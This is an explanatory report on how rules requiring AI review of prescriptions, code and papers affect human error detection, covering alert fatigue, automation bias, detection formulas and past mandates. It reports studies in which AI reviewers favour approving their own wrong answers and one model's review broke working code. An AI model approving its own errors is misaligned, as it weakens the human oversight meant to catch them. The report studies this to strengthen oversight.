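# How mandated AI review of work products changes the quality of human oversight

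## What an AI review mandate requires of people

An AI review mandate is a rule, set by an organization or by law, that an AI must review a work product before anyone uses or releases it. A work product is a finished or draft piece of work that someone is responsible for, such as a prescription, a scan report, a code change or a referee's report on a scientific paper. Under the mandates discussed here, a person, who may be the author or someone else, still judges the work and can approve, change or reject it. Researchers and managers disagree about whether people in that position check better or worse when an AI has also reviewed the work.

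Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has a rule of this kind. Whenever a clinician typing notes into the electronic record moves on from a key field, such as diagnosis or medications, the record system sends the notes so far to a large language model, an AI system that processes and produces text. The model returns a color with a short explanation. Green means no concern, yellow appears as a bell the clinician may open or ignore, and red is a pop-up the clinician must view and acknowledge before going on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) shows a visit in which a red warning concerned an unnecessary antibiotic and the clinician took it off the prescription, though the clinician was free to leave it on.

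### Three levels of requirement

Mandates for AI review vary in what they require of people. The lightest require only that the work be run through the AI, so a person could comply without ever looking at a result. Penda meets this requirement by starting the check automatically.

A stricter mandate requires the person to read the findings, which are the problems that the AI reviewer reports in a work product. In clinical software, people usually call a finding an alert. Penda's red pop-ups are an example of this stricter requirement.

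The strictest level requires the person to comply with a finding or justify an override, which is a decision to proceed despite the finding. An override is appropriate when the finding is wrong or irrelevant to the case. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built a simulated prescribing system that worked this way. When an alert appeared, the prescriber had to remove the medicine or give a reason for keeping it.

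At each level, the organization gets less than the wording suggests. A log can prove that the check ran and that someone clicked, but a click is poor evidence that they read the review. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles on prescribing alerts and did not count acknowledging an alert as accepting it, because people who get too many alerts click the button just to get past the pop-up. Written reasons have a similar weakness. Some systems let prescribers override an alert by stating that they will monitor the patient, but one study in that review found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of such cases.

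A separate choice is whether the software uses a soft stop or a hard stop. The person who sees a soft stop can dismiss it, as with Penda's red pop-up or a box that accepts any typed reason. A hard stop blocks the action or requires a third party's permission. It secures compliance by taking the decision away from the checker, and Hussain and colleagues note that hard stops have in some cases kept patients from getting potentially life-saving treatment in time.

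### AI checking people, and people checking AI

Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act require people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Neither requires AI to check human work, though the two kinds of rule are easy to confuse. Article 14, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a legal analysis of these articles, argues that until late 2027 contracts, if anything, will determine whether the human fallback is real.

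Many workplaces now have both kinds of rule. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, combines AI reviews with human approval that depends on risk, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026). The team's own account, *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026), says it aims to minimize human review time without increasing incidents or reverts (changes that someone has to undo). In a vendor-sponsored survey reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote.

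Outsiders can find it hard to tell which rule applies. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon now needed a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes, but Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement.

A single mandate also combines both kinds of rule, because findings are AI output and a person who must respond to them is already checking an AI. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, one of whom expected to have to "review code and also the AI review of the code." That is more work than reviewing the code alone, and budgeting no time for it amounts to assuming that the AI review needs no checking.

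### Errors, alarms and the two ways of going wrong

Suppose a clinic writes 1,000 prescriptions, 50 of which contain an error. The AI reviewer flags 40 of those 50, so its sensitivity, the share of real errors that it flags, is 80%. It also falsely flags 95 of the 950 correct prescriptions. Staff therefore see 135 findings, of which 40 are real. The positive predictive value, the share of findings that point to a real error, is about 30%.

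A checker who handled every one of those findings perfectly would override 95 of them, giving an override rate (the share of findings that people override) of 70%. So a high override rate does not by itself show careless checking, and a low one may mean that people are accepting false alarms. Real figures are just as ambiguous. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) found override rates from 46% to 96% across 23 studies, and the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

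That leaves ten prescriptions with an error that the AI did not flag. Independent detection is the chance that the human checker finds such an error. It is probably the easiest thing for a mandate to lower without anyone noticing, because nothing on the screen points to those ten prescriptions and missed errors don't get logged.

Alert fatigue is a lasting decline in appropriate responses to alerts after exposure to many of them. According to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, most prescribing alerts have no clinical consequence, so clinicians should ignore most of them, but they then ignore the critical ones as well. Hussain and colleagues cite an earlier example from aviation. Before a 1997 plane crash, control tower staff had disabled a low-altitude alarm because it so often went off falsely.

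The cause of alert fatigue is less settled than the name implies. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguished two explanations. One is overload, in which people have too many uninformative alerts to sort through in the time they have, and the remedy is to send fewer. The other is habituation, in which people respond less to an alert as they get used to it, and the remedy is to retire it or change its look. Records from 112 primary care clinicians between 2010 and 2013 favored overload. Clinicians who got more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, while acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not steadily decline. However, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a study from January 2026, still describes overriding as a habit that false positives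 create.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system too readily, either by accepting a wrong finding or by missing an error because the system did not flag it. Lyell and colleagues measured both in 120 senior medical students, who prescribed for invented patients. Every scenario contained one real prescribing error. Without alerts, the students missed it in 49% of scenarios. When the software failed to flag the real error and flagged a safe drug instead, they missed the error in 78% of scenarios and left out the safe drug in 64%, compared with 7% without alerts. The researchers had told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check, and the system included a drug reference.

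Students with little prescribing experience may be unusually easy to mislead, and experience protects people only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

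Alert fatigue makes people ignore findings, while automation bias makes them defer to the system. One person can have both, dismissing each warning but taking the absence of a warning as proof that the work is fine.

### A working test of real oversight

A person who only rubber-stamps an AI's output is formally in the loop and provides no meaningful oversight, as *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on human roles in AI systems, points out. Someone who writes or judges a mandate needs a way to tell this apart from the real thing. Oversight is real when the checker:

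- can find errors that the AI reviewer missed;
- can reject findings that are wrong;
- has the time and information to do so;
- has the authority to do so.

A pharmacist may be allowed to reject any warning but have only ten seconds for each one, which is too little time. A developer may see that a finding is mistaken but lack the authority to release the code until the AI reviewer withdraws it. Either could happen under a mandate that seems reasonable as written. Whether a mandate passes the test doesn't depend on which of the three levels of requirement it sets, since a comply-or-justify rule can pass and a rule that only asks people to read the findings can fail.

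The test borrows from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that an overseer needs four things: causal power over the system or its effects, knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Authority in the test corresponds to causal power, and the paper warns against "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that disregards what the overseer does. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention. The paper's example is a person watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander.

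The working test measures performance. It does not assess intentions separately, because an organization can hardly inspect them. The organization can place known errors in the workflow, called seeded errors, to see whether people catch what the AI did not flag. A checker who only wants to clear the queue will miss seeded errors, regardless of the job description.

Time, information and authority are easier to write into a policy than to supply. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary framework, warns that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. It also describes a more demanding goal, synergy, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. The four-part test does not require synergy, so a checker could pass it and still add too little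 to justify the check.

### Why the evidence starts in healthcare, and where it stops applying

Healthcare has the longest record because prescribing moved onto computers early, with software that had built-in warnings about interactions, allergies and doses. The studies that Poly and colleagues collected reach back to prescriptions written in 2000. In the United States, tens of billions of dollars in federal stimulus money then helped spread electronic records, and the alerts with them. The systems log each alert and the response to it, so researchers have been able to study millions of human decisions about machine warnings. Software teams and scientific journals have no comparable record for AI review yet.

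Older alerts are a weak analogy for current AI reviewers in one important respect, because they applied fixed rules to narrow facts, such as whether two drugs on a list interact. Penda's earlier software worked this way, using decision trees for some common conditions. Together with other quality work at the time, it raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90%, but Korom and colleagues call it narrow in scope because large gaps remained in history taking, diagnosis and patient management. A language model takes in the whole note and can comment on any part of it.

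This probably changes how the checker interprets a review that finds no problems. A doctor who knows that the software compares drug pairs also knows that it has not considered the diagnosis. When the reviewer covers everything, the lack of findings suggests that the whole work is sound, and the checker is likely to be more tempted to skip reading it. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the related concern that these models' fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

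Current AI reviewers also explain their findings. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 radiology study, treats this as a key strength because physicians can check the reasoning. Older drug interaction alerts gave physicians much less to check. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

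Fixed rules were also easier to learn about from experience because they stayed the same until someone edited them. Penda, by contrast, built its tool so that its staff could easily swap in a different model, and one model's record of good performance doesn't show that its replacement will perform well. The older studies are therefore a better guide to how people respond to interruptions, false alarms and confident advice than to how often an AI reviewer will be right.

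### A second pair of eyes, or a reason to stop looking

People who favor mandates expect the AI to serve as a second reviewer that does not get tired and catches routine mistakes, so the person can spend the time saved on what needs judgment. Several developers in the survey by Dorner and colleagues hoped for less discussion of code style and more of architecture. These benefits depend on the person continuing to review the work.

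Skeptics expect people to stop reading carefully once an AI has reviewed every item, because a careful reading seems redundant, especially after a hundred items in a row with nothing wrong. That would leave the AI's review as the only real check. Even that check is in doubt when an AI also produced the work. A respondent in the same survey feared that an AI would miss a mistake because it had made the mistake itself.

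Lyell and colleagues' experiment supports both expectations. The students who did badly with faulty alerts missed the genuine error in only 8% of scenarios when the alerts were correct, compared with 49% when they had no alerts.

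## Estimating whether AI review raises or lowers error detection

Mandated AI review helps people catch some errors by flagging them, but it may also lead them to miss others that they used to find on their own. A short formula puts the gain and the loss on the same scale.

### The formula

Once an AI has reviewed a batch of work, the errors in it fall into two groups. The AI flags a share *a* of them, which is its sensitivity, and leaves the rest, 1 − *a*, unflagged. People act on a correct finding with probability *c*, so they fix a share *a*·*c* of all errors because of the AI. They find an unflagged error with probability *h₁*, which is independent detection, and this adds (1 − *a*)·*h₁*. Total detection is the sum:

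*D* = *a*·*c* + (1 − *a*)·*h₁*

Let *h₀* be the share of errors that people found when they had no AI. The mandate breaks even when *D* equals *h₀*. Subtracting *a*·*c* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *a* gives the independent detection that this requires:

*h₁* = (*h₀* − *a*·*c*) / (1 − *a*)

The mandate raises total detection if people do better than this on unflagged errors and lowers it if they do worse. The formula leaves out false alarms, which take time and do harm when people accept them. It also gives a fatal dosing error the same weight as a trivial slip.

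### Two worked examples

Suppose staff at the clinic whose 1,000 prescriptions contained 50 errors used to find 30 of them unaided, so *h₀* is 0.60. A mediocre AI reviewer flags 25 of the errors (*a* = 0.5), and staff act on 20 of those findings (*c* = 0.8). To match their old total of 30, staff must still find 10 of the 25 errors that the AI missed, a rate of 0.40. The formula gives the same result, (0.60 − 0.40) / 0.5 = 0.40. If staff find a smaller share of the missed errors, the clinic catches fewer errors than it did before it had the AI.

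Suppose a better reviewer flags 40 of the 50 errors (*a* = 0.8) and staff act on 36 of those findings (*c* = 0.9). That is already more than 30. The break-even value is −0.6, and since detection can't be negative, the mandate can't lower the total, however inattentive staff become. If they stop looking for errors themselves, total detection is still 72%, but they catch none of the ten errors the AI missed, so the clinic has no check on what the AI overlooks.

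An organization should therefore report *D* and *h₁* separately. The second clinic, for example, succeeds on total detection but fails on independent detection.

Lyell and colleagues found the same split in a prescribing experiment with real people. At the rates they measured, software raises total detection if it flags more than about 41% of errors. However, people find only 22% of the errors it misses, compared with 51% when they work without alerts.

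### What AI reviewers catch now

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides estimates of *a* for software engineering, using a benchmark of 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. People had found half of the bugs while reviewing the code change that introduced them, and the other half only after that change was merged into the main code. The researchers gave AI agents each original change without telling them that it contained a bug, and counted the bug as caught if any of the agent's five top-ranked comments identified it. The best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs. Five months earlier, the figure with Opus 4.6 was 47.7%.

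A plan can't simply use 71.9% for *a*, because *a* depends on how much people read. For the same agent, it is about 42% if developers read only the top comment and about 77% if they read ten. It also depends on the work, since the agents did worse on large changes and on changes meant to fix another bug. On 800 further tasks from two private code repositories at one large company, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines. A fall of that size would bring the best agent's *a* to roughly 0.5, the value for the mediocre reviewer in the clinic.

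The benchmark also contains only bugs that somebody eventually found. What share of all bugs the agents catch is unknown.

### Why a diligent checker may still find little

A low *h₁* may mean only that the AI has flagged the easy errors, rather than that staff have become lazy. In the example of the mediocre reviewer, suppose that the 30 errors staff used to find included 20 of the 25 that the AI now flags and 10 of the other 25. Staff who read as carefully as before will find 10 of the 25 unflagged errors, so *h₁* is 0.40 even though *h₀* was 0.60. The mandate still doesn't increase the number of errors caught, because staff act on 20 of the flagged errors and would have found 20 in that group unaided.

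Splitting the old detection rate makes this explicit. Let *h_f* be the share of the now-flagged errors that people found without AI, and *h_u* the same share for the unflagged ones. Then:

*D* − *h₀* = *a*·(*c* − *h_f*) + (1 − *a*)·(*h₁* − *h_u*)

The first term is the gain on flagged errors and the second is the change on unflagged ones. Testing whether people are checking less requires comparing *h₁* with *h_u*, because comparing it with *h₀* makes people appear to be checking less even when they are still careful.

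The code benchmark suggests that bugs the AI misses tend to be harder for people too. The best agent missed 281 of the 1,000 bugs, and human reviewers had caught 102 of those, or 36%. Of the 719 bugs that the agent caught, human reviewers had caught 398, or 55%. The exact percentages depend on the benchmark's even split between bugs found early and late, but the split doesn't explain the gap between the two rates.

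Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. The 82.1% is an upper limit because it assumes developers act on every correct comment and read everything else as carefully as before. If they acted on 80% of correct comments and stopped looking for bugs themselves, the total would be about 58%.

Some errors are hard for AI and human reviewers alike because the same thing misleads them. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both described the intended behavior. A hurried person could easily make the same mistake. The AI's comments can also misdirect attention. Agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%, so a developer may well get a comment about the right file but the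 wrong problem. Yang and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which AI reviews shifted expert developers' attention toward minor issues without helping them find more serious ones.

### When an AI also wrote the work

The changes in the benchmark date back as far as 2015, so people must have written many of them. When an AI writes the work, *a* may be lower, because a reviewer built on the same model may miss the model's mistakes.

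*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly small models that answer questions about medical images. When asked to check answers, the models approved 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. Every model was also more likely to approve its own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, even though the researchers hid which model had produced each answer. Answering the question again without seeing the original answer didn't solve the problem, because it led to the same error or a compatible one in 79% of cases.

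The obvious remedy, using an AI reviewer from another developer, does help. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that checking by a different model family brought the largest gains and self-checking the smallest.

The errors of different developers' models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported 87% agreement on wrong answers to questions about Colombian law. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of those questions right,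 while the best single model got 90.5%.

Larger panels have the same limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine AI judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, finds some open-ended mathematics and code tasks that every model fails, so choosing among their answers can't produce a correct one.

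Most of these studies used questions with a fixed answer, which is a different task from reviewing a document or a program. Two experiments come closer to that kind of review, and in both the reviewer's ability matters as well as its difference from the writer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. One review by the writing model plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the writing model found 42.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study is also small and has only one author.

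In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewing model could rewrite a solution but not run it. Claude's review raised the share of Codex's solutions that worked from 71.6% to 89.7%, and Codex's review of its own solutions raised it to 84.5%. Of Claude's solutions, 91.4% worked both before and after Claude reviewed them. Codex's review lowered that share to 82.8%, fixing three solutions but breaking thirteen. If AI review were mandated, a person would have to notice and reject changes that break working solutions.

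*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models make fewer surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, and that AI checkers catch a smaller share of their wrong answers. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar pattern in advanced mathematics. An organization that upgrades its writing model may therefore see fewer errors overall while *a* goes down. Independent detection probably falls too, since contradictions are the kind of error a quick human reader would notice. An organization should measure *a* on work from its own writing model, and again whenever the writing or checking model changes.

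### Why people put in less effort

Errors that are hard to find only partly explain a low *h₁*. People also choose how carefully to look, and economists treat that choice as a response to incentives.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organization that can give the final decision to a person or an AI. The AI identifies the best option with probability *E*, and the person does so with probability *e*, which rises with effort that the person finds burdensome. If the AI has authority, the person's work matters only when the AI finds no option, so the reward for effort is proportional to 1 − *E*. If the person has authority, the reward is proportional to 1 − *βE*, where *β* is the value the person gets from the AI's choice as a fraction of the value of their own favorite, and is at most 1.

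In the model, people put in less effort as the AI gets better, whether the person or the AI decides. People who have the authority to decide put in at least as much effort as people who don't. In the simplest version of the model, with *E* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.5, effort is 0.6 if the person decides and 0.2 if the AI does.

A better AI can therefore leave the organization worse off. Suppose the person and the organization want exactly the same thing. In the simplest version of the model, a person with no AI always works out the best option. Given an AI that succeeds half the time, the person puts in less effort and works out the best option only half the time, so at least one of them succeeds in only 75% of cases. The organization may then prefer a less reliable AI, or even one biased toward options the person dislikes, because the person will work harder to avoid depending on it.

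The model overstates the benefit of review because it assumes that an AI that fails gives no recommendation, which makes the failure visible. But an AI reviewer that misses an error returns the same clean result as it would for sound work.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested how AI quality affects effort in an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so each had a known correct answer. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was and got feedback on the first 12 applications. The results below come from the other 32 and are adjusted for differences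 between recruiters.

| AI assistance | Followed its advice | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

This experiment offers only weak evidence that better AI leads to worse decisions, though people often cite it as proof. The one-point gap in correct decisions between recruiters using the two imperfect AIs could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI did better only on a ten-point scale that also counted their confidence, and that difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06). The evidence on time is much stronger. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with no AI, while those with the better AI did not.

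### Whether less effort is a problem

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite lesson from the same numbers. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, while recruiters who used it were right 74% of the time. In Collins's view, the recruiters did harm by overruling the AI too often, and people should be taken out of simple prediction tasks altogether. Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more hopeful about the results on time and effort.

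*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) extends the argument to software. Monperrus argues that human review of AI-written code becomes a rubber stamp because the code looks right and real scrutiny takes too long, and that AI agents should therefore do the routine reviewing. People would review only high-risk changes, new designs and code that the law requires a named person to answer for. Monperrus accepts that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots, and suggests requiring several independent agents to agree. That safeguard is weaker than it sounds, given the evidence on correlated errors.

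Others hold that oversight exists for the cases in which the AI fails, so the AI's average accuracy is irrelevant. Yang and colleagues would leave only narrow, low-consequence changes to AI alone and keep an accountable person in charge of the rest. In their data, however, human reviewers were worse than agents at spotting severe bugs, though better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain.

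Collins is probably right about tasks like the recruiters', where the AI gives an answer in every case and someone has measured how often it is right. Review is different because nothing alerts staff to the errors the AI misses, and *a* can change. At the clinic with the better reviewer, staff have stopped looking for errors themselves, and total detection is 72%. If a new model or a new kind of patient cuts *a* from 0.8 to 0.5, total detection drops to 45%, well below the 60% that staff caught unaided before the mandate. Their responses to findings would not reveal the drop, since they would still act on 90% of the correct ones. If they had kept independent detection at 0.30, total detection would still be 60%.

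That protection requires a lot of reading. If the AI flags 40 real errors and 95 correct prescriptions, as in the clinic's original figures, 865 prescriptions remain unflagged, and ten of them contain an error. Staff with an independent detection of 0.40 would find four of the ten, or one for every 216 prescriptions they read. The reading is probably worthwhile if the errors are tenfold overdoses, but it is a waste of time if they are misspelled names.

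## Choosing between requiring AI review and offering it

If an organization lets staff choose when to use an AI reviewer, they run some of their work through it and skip the rest, as clinicians at Penda could when its AI gave advice only on request. Requiring review mainly affects the work they would have skipped.

### What a requirement adds

Suppose that staff with an optional AI reviewer submit a share *u* of their work to it. They detect a share *D* of the errors in that work. In the rest they still detect *h₀*, the share they find without AI. A requirement raises *u* to 1. Let *D_m* be the share of errors detected in the work that staff now have to submit. If errors are equally common throughout, and willing users carry on as before, total detection changes by:

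(1 − *u*)·(*D_m* − *h₀*)

The requirement therefore does little if most people already use the reviewer, and it does harm if *D_m* is below *h₀*. *D_m* can be below *h₀* even when *D* is high, because the requirement adds people who didn't want to use the reviewer.

At the clinic whose AI flags 80% of errors, staff who have stopped looking for errors themselves detect 72%, compared with 60% before they had the AI. If staff choose to submit 40% of prescriptions for review, total detection is about 65%. Requiring review of every prescription raises it to 72% if reluctant staff respond as willing staff do. But if reluctant staff act on only half of the correct findings and also stop looking for errors themselves, total detection falls to about 53%, which is lower than without the AI. Once reluctant staff stop looking, requiring review detects fewer errors than offering it unless they act on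 at least 75% of correct findings.

In practice, people don't choose at random what to submit for review. If they already submit the work they have doubts about, a requirement adds mostly sound work, and reviewing it turns up few errors. Reviewing the added work turns up more if the errors are in work that nobody doubted. The formula doesn't show which case is more common, but several older mandates give some idea. Each made an optional check mandatory, though most predate AI reviewers and involve a database, a checklist or a simple program.

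### Drug databases that doctors had to open

US states keep databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed to each patient. A doctor who looks up a patient can see whether other doctors are already prescribing opioids. Many states at first left checking the database to the doctor's judgment, and few doctors did it. States then began to require a check before certain prescriptions. Kentucky was among the first to impose a broad requirement, in 2012.

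*The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2018) compared states as these laws took effect, using claims from Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. Where the law required doctors to query the database, the share of patients getting opioids from five or more prescribers fell by 8%, and the share using five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15%. Databases that doctors could choose whether to consult had no detectable effect. Requirements also had a larger effect when they applied in broad circumstances than when they applied only if the doctor was suspicious. Optional checks rely on doctors' suspicion, which was evidently a poor guide to which patients they should look up.

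Compliance was also fairly easy to verify, because the database logs each query and a state can compare a doctor's queries with their prescriptions. A doctor could still open the record without reading it, but the record is short and contains facts that they can't get from examining the patient.

Later studies qualify this success. *Hassle Costs versus Information* (Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson, 2024) attributed most of the fall in opioid prescribing under Kentucky's requirement to doctors avoiding the trouble of making the query, and a smaller part to what they learned from it. *Must-access prescription drug monitoring programs and the opioid overdose epidemic* (Kim, 2021) found that heroin deaths rose after states introduced such requirements, presumably because some patients turned to illegal drugs.

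The same ambiguity could arise with AI review. If a software team has fewer faulty changes after a mandate, the lower count alone doesn't show whether its developers are checking better or putting off small fixes to avoid the review.

### A statistics checker in peer review

Statcheck is a program that checks psychology papers for arithmetic inconsistencies. Researchers usually report a test statistic, the degrees of freedom (which reflect the sample size) and a p-value, which indicates how surprising the result would be if there were no real effect. The first two numbers determine the third, so statcheck can recalculate it. If a paper reports a t-statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value of .01, statcheck flags it, because the p-value should be about .04.

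Two journals, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, made statcheck part of peer review, which let authors fix inconsistencies before publication. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline in Statistical-Reporting Inconsistencies* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) compared them with two similar journals that had not, using more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 reported statistics from before and after the change. Inconsistencies fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used statcheck. This was also true of the more serious inconsistencies, where the recalculated p-value changes whether the result counts as statistically significant.

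The journals chose to adopt statcheck, so editors who already cared about reporting may account for part of the difference. Nuijten and Wicherts call their evidence preliminary. Still, the mechanism is plausible. In a 2017 validation study by Nuijten and colleagues, statcheck correctly passed 96% to 100% of consistent results and caught 85% to 100% of inconsistent ones, depending on the settings. An author can confirm a flagged inconsistency in a minute and correct the number. Anyone can also run statcheck on the published article to check an author's claim that the problem is fixed.

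Authors can still usually avoid the check by moving a result into a table, because statcheck reads only results reported in a standard format in the running text. The study also measured only the kind of error that statcheck looks for. It doesn't show whether knowing that the program had checked the numbers changed how carefully referees read the rest of the paper, where they have to find errors independently.

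### Imaging advice with little to say

In 2014 the US Congress passed a law to reduce unnecessary scans. According to *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*, a page from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, clinicians would have to consult approved software when ordering a CT, MRI, PET or nuclear medicine scan for a Medicare patient in an outpatient setting or emergency department. The software would report that the order met expert criteria, that it did not, or that no criteria applied. Clinicians would not have to follow its advice.

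The agency defined compliance by paperwork. According to the American Medical Association's guide *Reporting appropriate use criteria in claims for Medicare patients*, the ordering physician had to send the name of the software and its answer along with the order. The provider who performed the scan then had to enter both as codes on the bill. Medicare would eventually have refused to pay bills without the codes, which would have penalized that provider when the ordering physician skipped the check. The law also called for identifying up to 5% of ordering physicians as outliers, who would need advance approval for the scans they ordered.

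Medicare never began refusing payment. It started a voluntary period in July 2018, then a penalty-free testing period in January 2020, which it kept extending. It withdrew the regulations effective January 2024, and CMS has given no date for a restart. APS Medical Billing's *2024 Update* (2024) attributes the pause to the cumbersome reporting on claims.

Since the rule never took full effect, its effects have to be estimated from studies of the software. A Medicare trial program tested such software from 2011 to 2013. RAND's *Use of Clinical Decision Support Tools Leads to Small Reduction* (2015) reports that 3,340 clinicians placed 117,348 orders during the program, and that the software could not match most of them to any criteria. The share of orders rated appropriate rose slightly. *Medicare Imaging Demonstration Final Evaluation* (Timbie, Hussey and colleagues, 2014) also found only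 small changes in ordering. Many clinicians said they had not seen the guidelines.

A randomized trial then tested software that could score most orders. *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging* (Doyle, Abraham and colleagues, 2019) studied 3,511 clinicians at Aurora Health Care in Wisconsin for a year. Aurora made clinicians pick the reason for a scan from a list, which left less than a quarter of orders without a score. The software scored orders from 1 to 9 for all the clinicians, but only a randomly chosen half saw the results. Those clinicians got a pop-up when an order scored below 7 and a better alternative existed. The original order stayed in place unless the clinician chose something else.

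Clinicians who saw the pop-ups placed about 6% fewer of the orders that would trigger one, or roughly one fewer per clinician over the year, from an average of 17. The total number of expensive scans did not change significantly. The 6% may overstate the improvement in care, because clinicians could change the stated reason instead of the scan. In an example from Doyle and colleagues, the score for a head CT scan rises from 3 to 9 if the clinician changes "headache" to "thunderclap headache", a sudden and severe kind.

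Studies without a control group were much more encouraging. Doyle and colleagues cite several before-and-after studies in which likely inappropriate scans fell by 50% to 80% when hospitals introduced such software. A later observational study, *Improved Appropriateness of Advanced Diagnostic Imaging After Implementation of Clinical Decision Support* (2021), also reported better appropriateness scores. The randomized estimate is more credible because hospitals often introduce software alongside other efforts to reduce scanning, and because scores can improve when people learn which reasons score well.

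### Checklists that hospitals ticked

Under the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, the operating team pauses at set points to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, Haynes and colleagues found that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of operations after the hospitals introduced the checklist. In 2010 Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

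*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted its checklist. Hospitals reported almost complete compliance. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate during follow-up fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Either change could easily be due to chance. O'Leary and colleagues (2016) later studied children's operations in Ontario and found complication rates of 4.08% before checklists were adopted and 4.12% after.

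Leape (2014), in *The Checklist Conundrum*, replied that the Ontario checklist probably failed because teams ticked the boxes without carrying out the checks, and that the province had given them too little time and training to do better. Defenders can explain away any failure by saying that people didn't do it properly, but researchers can test that claim by watching. Levy and colleagues (2012) observed 142 operations at a children's hospital in Texas, where records showed that teams had completed the pre-incision part of the checklist every time. No team carried out all 13 items, and the average was 4.

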